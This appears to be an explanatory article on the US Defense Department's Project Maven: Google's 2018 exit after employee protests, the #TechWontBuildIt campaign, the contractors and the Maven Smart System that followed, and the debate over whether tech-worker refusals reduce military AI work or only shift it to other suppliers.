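# Project Maven after Google, and the dispute over whether #TechWontBuildIt works

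## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and the start of #TechWontBuildIt

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme that applies artificial intelligence to military surveillance data. It began in April 2017 with drone video and later added satellite images and other material. Google joined in September 2017. In 2018 several thousand of its employees protested, and the company agreed to let its contract lapse. Other contractors then carried on the work. The protest became a model for tech workers elsewhere who, under the slogan #TechWontBuildIt, refused to build military, immigration-enforcement and surveillance technology. It also started a dispute over whether such refusals stop the work or just move it to another supplier (substitution).

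### What Maven was for

By 2017 the Pentagon was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed having AI watch some of it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes the first demonstration. For $120,000, a startup trained a model on unclassified drone footage to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense.

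Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded the programme on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the US Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017). The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). It had to label data, develop or buy algorithms, find computing power to run them, and fit the results, in 90-day sprints, into programs of record (formally approved acquisition programmes with their own budget lines). Before Google had signed a contract, the plan was already for the team to carry similar technology into other areas of defence intelligence if the sprints succeeded.

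The algorithms were detection models, which find and label objects in images. People mark the objects in a lot of footage, and the model learns from those examples to find the same kinds of object in new footage. In the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor said the immediate focus was 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Cukor added that AI would not be "selecting a target" any time soon.

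Intelligence analysts were using the programme for drone strikes against ISIS in the Middle East little more than six months after the department announced it, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of the detections were wrong even after improvements.

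### Google's contract

Google worked for the Pentagon through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, rather than directly, on terms that barred press releases without mutual consent. *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) made the details public, drawing on internal emails from September 2017. In those emails, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team described a five-month race against other large technology companies and put the deal at $25–30 million, of which $15 million would go to Google over 18 months.

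Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, gave staff a smaller figure, telling them that the contract was "only" for $9 million. The figure that later angered them most was $250 million a year, which The Intercept took to be the revenue Google eventually expected. Black wrote that, as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year", which could mean the whole programme's budget rather than Google's share. Either way, the sales team did not regard Maven as a small one-off. Black also tied it to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing and called the fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

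Accounts of what Google supplied differ too. The company told employees that it was only providing open-source software. Gizmodo (2018) pointed out that this complicated the protesters' demand, since the military could go on using such software without Google's help. But the leaked work timeline describes custom development. It records engineers refining the product with the military, including its user interface, and a visit to Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use it. The core of the work was "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" of certain objects.

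### The protest of 2018

Some Google employees objected to the contract from the start. A Google organiser who used the pseudonym Kim told the writer Ben Tarnoff that a group of employees first went through official channels, without success, and then described the project on the company's internal social network. Word spread widely in late February 2018. On 6 March, Conger and Cameron (2018) broke the story in Gizmodo with *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google replied that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

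As Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, more than 3,100 Google workers, including dozens of senior engineers, had by 4 April signed an open letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Guardian printed the text as *We work for Google* (2018). The signatories demanded that Google cancel the project immediately, and that it adopt and enforce a clear policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Greene had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, but they answered that the military, once it had the technology, could easily use it to help with both.

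Press reports then contradicted management's account. In mid-April the news site Defense One quoted a senior defence official who called Maven a "pathfinder" for further work with Google, as Fortune (2018) relayed. Greene told a staff meeting that week that the company would sign no similar contract until it had written ethical principles. By the middle of May about a dozen employees were resigning and the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures, according to Gizmodo. Tarnoff's interview gives higher totals of nearly 5,000 signatures and dozens of resignations. More than 700 academics signed a letter of support. The leaked emails appeared on 31 May. Kim thought the exposure of what leadership had said about the contract did as much damage as anything the organisers had done.

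On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as Bloomberg reported in Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Three people told Gizmodo, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*, that Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is unusually direct evidence that a protest caused a corporate decision, although it comes from anonymous sources.

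### What Google promised, and what it did not

Six days later, on 7 June, Google published its AI Principles. Most of the document consists of general aims such as avoiding unfair bias. The part that bears on Maven is a list of applications that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and anything else that serves mainly to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
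- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- anything meant for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised principles of human rights and international law.

Each item leaves room for interpretation. A model that labels trucks in drone video for an analyst to check is not obviously a weapon, and someone at Google would have to decide whether it "directly" facilitates injury. The principles do not mention Maven and could be read as permitting it. Google made its commitment to leave in a separate post by Greene (2018), *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, which ruled out follow-on Maven contracts.

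Greene said Google Cloud "honors its contracts", so the work would continue until the contract ended, and the employees' demand for immediate cancellation failed. Their demand for a ban on all warfare technology led to a narrower ban on weapons and some surveillance, which Google dropped in February 2025, less than seven years later. Google never gave up military work altogether, and in the principles it promised to continue such work in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue.

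Google stopped building detection models for Maven but did not cut every tie to the programme. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that the company taking over the work would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Walker distinguished this basic computing service from Google's AI services and said Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor.

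The principles also contributed to Google's decision not to bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google had been a contender until it announced the decision on 8 October 2018. In a statement carried by Fox Business in *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, a spokesperson said that the company "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles and that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications. The spokesperson also said that Google would have offered a solution for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had opened the contract to several vendors, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (pbokelly, 2018).

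Activists deserve some credit for this, since the principles would probably not have existed in that form without them. It is hard to say how much, because Google also had commercial reasons to stay out. It lacked the certifications for part of the job and disliked the single-vendor format.

### From one company to a slogan

The Tech Workers Coalition, a loose network with no central organiser, began by helping cafeteria workers and bus drivers on tech campuses to unionise. In April 2018 it launched a petition that asked Google to abandon Maven and asked other large companies, including IBM and Amazon, to refuse work for the Defense Department. After Google gave way, the coalition's newsletter *Issue 6* (2018) announced open forums called #TechWontBuildIt for 2 July in the San Francisco and Seattle areas. More than 100 people came to the San Francisco meeting, according to KQED's *In a Direct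 Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize*. They discussed engineers' leverage over what companies build. Many would speak to reporters only anonymously.

By then workers at three other companies had written letters of their own, mostly about immigration enforcement and policing.

| Company | What the workers asked for | Response by late July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An end to its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), worth $19.4 million | The chief executive defended the contract and said it did not aid family separations |
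| Amazon | No face recognition for police; no service to Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplied ICE, or to other partners that enabled ICE; openness about police use | No public answer |
| Salesforce | An end to its contract with Customs and Border Protection | The company offered $1 million to immigrants' groups and kept the contract |

In a Guardian article that month, *Tech workers must unite to defeat America's deportation machine*, Marisa Franco, a co-founder of the Latinx organising network Mijente, explained why she thought Google had yielded when these companies had not. All four had faced bad headlines and outside campaigns, Franco (2018) argued, but the pressure from inside Google was greater and more persistent. The signature counts are consistent with this, with about 4,000 at Google, more than 650 at Salesforce and a little over 100 on Microsoft's letter when it began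 to circulate. But four cases are too few to settle the question. Google had avoided most military work before Maven and had once made "don't be evil" its motto, so it had more of a reputation to lose. It was also giving up a contract that it had held for less than a year.

The campaign's strategy depends on skilled workers being scarce. Students at Stanford University, who pledged not to interview with Google until it ruled out military work, told The Nation in *How Tech Workers Are Fighting Back Against Collusion With ICE* that building AI takes highly trained people who are "not in high supply", so withholding their labour gives them power. An employer that cannot easily replace its engineers has to weigh missed deadlines, resignations and failed recruitment against the value of a contract. The coalition argued in *Issue 10* of its newsletter that corporations respond only to money.

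Scarcity at one company is enough to make that company withdraw, but it doesn't stop a competitor from taking the contract, so the theory needs refusal to spread. Kim told Tarnoff that colleagues often heard the objection "If we don't build it, someone else will", and answered that a refusal at one company "empowers workers at other companies" to do the same. This prediction about workers elsewhere was the least tested part of the theory in 2018. The anonymity at the San Francisco forum was not encouraging, since workers who are hard to replace as a group may still be easy to fire individually.

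### Four aims of a refusal

People who argue over whether the Maven protest worked often have different goals in mind. There are at least four, and a refusal can achieve one but not another.

The most ambitious aim is to end the programme, so that nobody builds the technology. The coalition's petition suggested this aim when it called on the whole industry to refuse Pentagon work, and Franco hoped to stop the "deportation machine". By this standard, a refusal fails if another supplier delivers the same thing at the same time, though a delay or a worse product would be a partial success.

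A narrower aim is to end one company's involvement. The Google letter asked that "Project Maven be cancelled", but the signatories addressed it to Pichai, who could cancel only Google's contract, not the Pentagon programme. They wrote that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, and that this did not make the work any less risky for Google. The protest largely achieved this aim, though almost a year later than the signatories wanted and with the exception for cloud servers.

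The letter's second demand was for a company policy, which would govern future contracts. The test of such a policy is what it forbids, whether the company ever loses business because of it, and how long it lasts.

The last aim is to avoid taking part oneself. One of the employees who resigned told Gizmodo that leaving was "the strongest possible statement". Newsweek's *Amazon Staff Demand Jeff Bezos Stop Selling Face-Scanning Tech to Police* quoted the Amazon signatories as declaring that they "refuse to contribute to tools that violate human rights". An engineer who quits for this reason achieves this aim by leaving, even if someone else takes over the work. Most of the protesters wanted more than that, and many held several of these aims at once.

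## Who did the work after Google, and how Maven grew

The usual short account is that Palantir took over Google's contract. An early example, The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019), relayed a Business Insider report whose anonymous source described Palantir building AI to analyse drone video under the internal name "Tron". In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023), Jack Poulson calls the idea of a takeover "questionable". He left Google's AI division in 2018 over its work on a secret Chinese search engine and now traces government contracts for an organisation called Tech Inquiry. The Maven records he found include large sums for Microsoft and Amazon.

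Google and Palantir also did different kinds of work, which the takeover story conflates. Google built detection models, while Palantir mainly contributed the software that shows the models' output on a map alongside other data. Palantir began that work in 2018, while Google was still under contract.

### The detection models

According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team kept using them afterward while a different company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work. Kraus does not name the company. It may have been the vendor that Kent Walker mentioned to Google staff in March 2019, but the email that The Intercept obtained does not name the vendor either.

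The Pentagon kept benefiting from Google's engineering for most of a year after Google left, then lost the maintainer because of a corporate acquisition. It is unclear how much that hurt the programme or who maintained the models next.

ECS Federal remained the prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government and hires subcontractors. Google had been one of its subcontractors, and ECS Federal continued with others after Google left. *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven* (Poulson, 2022) cites a Pentagon inspector general's count of the agreements Maven made between September 2018 and February 2020: three contracts with ECS Federal, one with a company called MORSE, and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. Poulson obtained details of two of those ECS Federal contracts and of a later one, AVALANCHE.

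| ECS Federal contract | Some of the work | Some of the subcontractors |
|---|---|---|
| KUBERA | Face recognition, radar images, captured enemy material, publicly available information about people and their networks | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Palantir, IBM, Clarifai, Scale AI, Rebellion Defense, Raytheon |
| PAVEMENT | Satellite images, recognition of sounds, a data centre at an air base in Kuwait | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Clarifai, Maxar |
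| AVALANCHE | Better labelling of radar images from drones, AI that runs close to the sensors | Amazon Web Services, Rebellion Defense, IBM, General Atomics, BAE Systems |

No single company replaced Google on these lists. The work had also spread well beyond the drone video that Google's engineers had handled.

Poulson's best-known finding is how much Maven work went to the two largest cloud companies. DatacenterDynamics, citing a report in Forbes, gives his figures as $30 million for Microsoft, which started in 2019, and $20 million for Amazon, which started in 2020. The total is more than three times the $15 million that Google's sales team had expected over 18 months. Microsoft and Amazon might have earned some of this money even if Google had stayed, since the Google employees who signed the 2018 letter wrote that both companies were already taking part. Subcontracts are also hard to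 trace. Poulson treats $50 million as a minimum, and by 2023 he could no longer tell from public records what either company was doing for Maven.

Poulson notes reports that contributions to Maven by Rebellion Defense, one of the newcomers, had failed. The company laid off about a third of its staff in 2023. In early 2023 Poulson also reported that Google had returned to related work, winning a small contract to sell the Pentagon and the Army National Guard AI for processing aerial imagery. Google would discuss the details only off the record, and it is unclear whether the contract had any use on the battlefield.

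### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

The first military users of Maven fed its detections into whatever software they already used to watch drone video. Kraus recounts that in 2018 Drew Cukor began working with several organisations, including Palantir and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, on a platform made for Maven. Cukor knew Palantir's products well because he had helped bring its data platform to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011. Palantir's prototype largely won out, and it became the Maven Smart System (MSS). The company's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team said the programme "brought Palantir back to life".

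Google's exit may have helped Palantir, but Palantir did not need it to get started. Kraus also does not mention Google among the organisations working on the platform.

The contracts grew quickly. Palantir held a $91.2 million Maven contract from September 2020 to November 2022, according to Poulson, more than the known totals for Microsoft and Amazon combined. In May 2023 the Pentagon published a notice justifying a further $13 million purchase without competitive bidding, on the grounds that rival systems lacked dozens, perhaps hundreds, of the necessary connections to other data sources. A dozen or more companies could supply detection models or parts of them, but by 2023 the Pentagon regarded Palantir as the only one that could supply the platform.

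CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public description of the software. MSS puts many feeds on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In the Pentagon's demonstrations of a strike, the process runs as follows:

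1. A detection model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.
2. The user selects the detection.
3. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, without leaving the program.

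Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them. MSS also has features that let users ask questions about the data in ordinary language. These features relied on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which fell out with the Pentagon in 2026.

A person still confirms each target, but their part can be small. One officer told Katrina Manson, whose book Kraus reviews, about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the Army's 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system. The Google employees who warned of this in 2018 were right about the programme's direction, although Google's models were only an early part of it.

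### Control, money and users

Maven began in the office of the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. In 2022 the Pentagon started to divide it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite and aerial imagery, and the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

| Date | Control | Money | Users of MSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pentagon begins to split Maven between the NGA and the CDAO | | |
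| November 2023 | NGA Maven becomes a program of record | | |
| May 2024 | | Palantir wins an MSS contract worth up to $480 million | |
| May 2025 | | Pentagon adds $795 million, for a total of nearly $1.3 billion | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | | | About 50,000 |
| March–April 2026 | Memo orders MSS to the CDAO and into a program of record | Pentagon requests $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network | |
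| September 2026 | Deadline for the program of record | | More than 100,000 |
| November 2026 | Pentagon renames the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office | | |

The split was slow, and in October 2022 an official blamed Congress for the delay (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Poulson dates the transfer to the NGA to January 2023. CSIS explains that under the new arrangement, the NGA produced the detection models, while the CDAO paid for MSS licences and managed the text-based functions.

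This is why Maven appears to have become a program of record twice. The NGA's share of the work became one on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*. The founders had planned to reach that status in 90-day sprints, but it took more than six years. On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, separately ordered officials to make MSS a program of record, move its administration from the NGA to the CDAO, and transfer its contracts to an existing Army agreement. The deadline was the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

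The new status would give MSS its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the trade publication DefenseScoop that this put it "in as permanent a position as a program can get" (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network.) Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven had grown so fast because it had very little structure, and doubted that it would have done so if it had become a program of record earlier.

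It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. In August an official would say only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), and the office kept MSS. Eleven days later the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the system. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still described the program of record as something a directive had called for.

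None of the sums in the table records money spent. The 2024 contract set a ceiling on spending, and the first order under it was for $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. The increase a year later covers more software licences and runs to May 2029, according to Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System*.

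The $2.3 billion is a request to Congress, and it also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related system that connects battlefield intelligence to weapons. The annual figure is unclear because the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists the sum as part of the request for fiscal 2027, but ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* spreads it over five years. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that more than $1.5 billion of requested money is for wider access to MSS. Budget officials quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) attribute the increase to the move from a "rapidly deployed product to program of record".

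Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests since not long after the Google controversy. The public contracts therefore show only part of its cost. In August 2026 Feinberg ordered up to $243.9 million for Palantir services connected with munitions production, but the memo does not specify which products the money would buy, so it is unclear whether this spending counts towards Maven.

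The user figures come from Palantir and from officials who favour the system. CSIS reports 20,000 users in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number had doubled every six months for more than two years. The later figures come from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the jump from 50,000 to over 100,000 to the war with Iran, but growth at the earlier rate would have produced it anyway. Doubling every six months from 20,000 gives about 50,000 users in January 2026 and roughly 125,000 by September.

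Not every user chooses targets. By September 2026 the Pentagon was also using MSS for logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). From 1 October the Marine Corps allowed accounts for authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), but having an account is weak evidence of how often someone uses the software.

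NATO also bought its own version of MSS from Palantir in the spring of 2025. The alliance has since cleared it for use on its networks and tested it in a 2026 exercise, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. The NATO version can run models from several companies, including Meta and France's Mistral.

### Maven in war

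The 18th Airborne Corps began testing MSS for targeting in 2020. Its first large use in a war came two years later, in Ukraine. By May 2022, Kraus recounts, the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces. Each was a package of data about a possible target, often with its elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans chose the name to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia directly. The corps passed 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on the busiest day, though the Ukrainians may not have struck all of them.

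The most quoted measure of efficiency comes from the same corps. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the US cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS quotes this assessment and calls it the most striking public measure of the productivity gains from MSS. If it is roughly right, MSS saves a lot of labour. But the Iraq cell worked in a real war, against an enemy trying to hide and deceive, which is harder than an exercise. The figure of 20 also covers only the cell, so it presumably leaves out the engineers who build and maintain the software.

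In 2026 the United States used MSS in the war with Iran and reportedly in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. CSIS credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. Harper reports that in September Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the software, since the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and orders. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's video demonstration had led people to conclude wrongly that AI was running the war.

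Harper reports Stanley's total without an error rate or a count of civilians killed. The total is evidence that the military struck quickly, but the 13,000 would include any wrongly identified buildings. Members of the Maven team argue that better detection spares civilians and friendly troops. Kraus considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, because commanders who can find targets more efficiently may also order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk.

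## Did refusal only shift the work? The arguments and the activists' replies

Maven grew much larger after Google left. Critics of the 2018 protest conclude that the Pentagon still got the programme and the refusal only changed who built it. Others make the harsher charge that the refusal led to deaths or helped worse suppliers. Activists have several replies, each to a different part of the criticism.

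### The substitution argument

Two days after Diane Greene told staff that the contract would lapse, Kate Conger of Gizmodo said in PBS News Hour's *Amid pressure from employees, Google drops Pentagon's Project Maven account* that it was "entirely likely" another cloud company would take Google's place. Chris Lynch, who ran a Pentagon unit that recruits engineers from the private sector, was blunter in the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*. He said that AI was coming to warfare whether or not companies turned down Maven, and that the only question was which American technologists would build it.

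The argument has four steps:

1. The Pentagon wanted AI to analyse drone video and would keep paying for it.
2. Other companies were ready to supply it when Google left.
3. They did supply it, and Maven kept growing.
4. Google's refusal therefore changed who built Maven, but not whether anyone built it.

There is good evidence that other companies were ready to do the work and did it. Current and former officials told the Center for Public Integrity that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over after Google's announcement, and the contract records show many companies working on Maven in the following years. Kraus writes that Microsoft and Amazon "were happy to take its place".

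But the conclusion also assumes that capable substitutes will always exist, that they are as fast and as good as the company that left, and that the refusal affects no other decision. Mahr (2026), in *Rethinking participatory technology assessment in security governance*, makes the strongest version of the argument, writing that the project "continued unabated" and that Palantir "seamlessly replaced Google". The claim about Palantir rests on the anonymously sourced press report about its "Tron" project, and the contract records don't support it. Maven's later budgets show that the programme survived, but not how far it would have got if Google had stayed.

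### Counting the net effect

The dispute is easier to follow with a definition:

**Net effect of a refusal = work withdrawn − work that substitutes do because of the withdrawal + reductions in other projects**

Work counts as substitution only if other companies took it on because of the withdrawal. Microsoft and Amazon were reportedly on Maven before Google left, so some of their later work was probably not substitution. The last term can also be negative if a refusal leads the government to spend more on something else.

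In an example with invented numbers, a company refuses to supply software that would have screened 100 hours of drone video a month for three years. A substitute screens 90 hours a month but starts six months late.

| Invented case | Hours of video |
|---|---|
| Work withdrawn (100 hours × 36 months) | 3,600 |
| Work the substitute does (90 hours × 30 months) | 2,700 |
| Net effect if nothing else changes | 900 |
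| Net effect if a second company also drops a 400-hour project | 1,300 |
| Net effect if the government instead pays for 1,000 extra hours elsewhere | −100 |

A substitute that sounds almost as good still leaves a quarter of the work undone over three years. If it then catches up completely, the loss stays at 900 hours, only 7.5% of what the original company would have done over ten years. So a refusal can have an effect in the short run and still look pointless a decade later. The last row of the table shows it can even backfire.

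The public record is too thin to fill in these terms for Maven, but it has something to say about each assumption.

### Were the substitutes as fast and as good?

Lynch argued that others would do the work Google refused, but he conceded that they would do it less well. Without the industry's best engineers, he warned, the Pentagon would pay for a "far less capable product" that might endanger troops and lead to mistakes. Peter Asaro, an academic who campaigned against autonomous weapons, also thought Google's participation would make a difference. In Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Quit in Protest Over Military Artificial Intelligence Program*, he said that the timeline for such weapons "would be moved up dramatically" if Google put its weight into their key components.

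Lucy Suchman, who wrote the academics' letter against Maven with Asaro and Lilly Irani, told Morrow (2018), in *Google says it will not renew Project Maven*, that resistance inside Google had put a "tangible obstacle" in the way of its growing relations with the Pentagon. She said this within a day or so of Greene's announcement, too early to know how large the obstacle would be. She also suspected, correctly, that Google would look for other ways to keep up those relations.

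Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) supports the activists here, reporting that the rupture with Google "set back" the Pentagon's development of military AI, but it gives no length for the delay. The delay to tools already in use was probably short, because Google kept working for nine months after the announcement and the Maven team kept using its algorithms after that. Any larger loss would have been the tools Google's engineers might have built next.

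A substitute can also be better than the company that left. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, boasted in December 2024 that Maven had "really changed the history of the world", a claim Kraus calls hyperbole. But Palantir's success came mainly from the platform, so it is poor evidence of how well anyone replaced Google's detection models.

### Effects on other decisions

Maven cost only about $70 million in 2017, but the Center for Public Integrity found that losing Google caused distress and even anger inside the Pentagon. Officials wrote in a 28 June 2018 memo to about 50 colleagues, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." They feared losing the experts they needed for later projects.

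The Pentagon responded by initially focusing its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on humanitarian missions and by asking an advisory board of technology executives and other experts to propose ethical principles for military AI. Officials had also been considering telling military engineers more clearly that Pentagon policy did not forbid autonomy in weapons, but the dispute led them to put this off, at least temporarily, while they tried to win the board's support.

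That delay is the best evidence, though modest, that the protest affected something beyond Google's contract. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the ethics review, did not expect it to change the autonomous weapons policy, and the public-relations effort was meant to bring more engineers into military work. It isn't obvious whether these effects count as positive or negative in the formula.

Some of the protesters cared most about the precedent. The AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* quotes Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, as saying that if management had faced no dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line." Her argument holds whether or not the protest stopped Maven, as long as it made the next such contract harder to sign. Google did become warier of defence projects for several years.

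Activists also credit the protest with exposing a hidden programme. The Pentagon had announced Maven in 2017, but employees did expose Google's part in it. Morrow's claim that Maven came to light only because employees opposed it is therefore too strong. Google had worked through ECS Federal, and its managers knew the contract would be unpopular. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, warned colleagues by email about what might happen if the media picked up a theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Suchman argued that trying to sign the contract quietly showed that its backers expected opposition.

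The substitution argument does not rebut this reply, because Google's role would stay public even if Palantir or Microsoft took over the work. But the exposure led to little public oversight. Mahr found no congressional hearing on Maven in that period, and says the debate stayed mostly inside the company, among experts and in the specialist press. Soon afterward, the programme became exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which made later contractors harder to identify.

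### Refusing at every company

The Tech Workers Coalition saw the possibility that other companies would take over the work as a reason to organise more widely. Its 2018 petition, *Tech should not be in the business of war*, therefore covered Google's rivals as well as Google, and called on tech workers to adopt binding ethical standards for AI. In the coalition's newsletter *Issue 3* (2018), Kim answered that one refusal encourages others.

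This answer is right in principle, since the work can only shift while others are willing to do it, but it would have been hard to put into practice. The coalition would have needed to reach the dozen or more defence firms that offered to take over, and people who join a weapons manufacturer have usually already accepted military work. Sean Heritage, the acting head of a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley, said in June 2018 that many people in the industry were willing to work with the military.

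Still, defence firms may not have been good substitutes for this kind of work. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity that they could go to the big contractors for jets and bombs, but that the leading AI work was at companies outside the defence industry. Eric Gillespie, founder of the data company Govini, said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). That count seems inconsistent with Google, Microsoft and Amazon all working on Maven, unless it left out subcontractors. If the pool of capable suppliers was nearly that small, a refusal by a few companies could have mattered a great deal.

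Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, tried to spread the refusals by founding a group called TechWontBuildIt Dublin in 2018. Eight years later she was less hopeful, telling Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that tech workers had never been well organised and layoffs had weakened them further. Google had also shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, which she saw as a lesson it had learned from Maven. On her account, the 2018 protest made the next one at Google harder, though it may have inspired workers elsewhere.

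### Responsibility for one's own part

Another reply is that the work does not become acceptable just because someone else will otherwise do it. The signatories of the coalition's petition promised never to "just follow orders".

Liz O'Sullivan acted on this view at Clarifai, an AI company that worked on Maven. She had asked its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Zeiler instead told staff at a meeting that Clarifai would probably provide technology for such weapons, and O'Sullivan quit the next day, according to Fortune's *At Amazon, Google and more, big tech employees are speaking out* (2019). She wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union that she "could not abide being part of that."

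Laura Nolan has described leaving Google in similar terms, though her final reason for quitting was the company's new AI Principles. In the Internet Health Report (2022), she argued that their ban on surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" meant little, because no treaty sets such norms. She also thought she could speak more freely outside the company.

Robert Work, Maven's founder, told a conference in June 2018 that Google's employees had created a "moral hazard" for themselves. The term usually describes people taking more risk because others will bear the consequences. Work meant that engineers who avoided involvement themselves were leaving soldiers, allies and civilians in more danger. On this view, people who refuse are responsible for those harmed by their refusal.

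The answer depends largely on whether one judges engineers by what they personally do or by what happens as a result. The argument from personal responsibility can justify resigning even if that changes nothing else, but it can't show that the refusal made anyone safer.

### Did the refusal cost lives?

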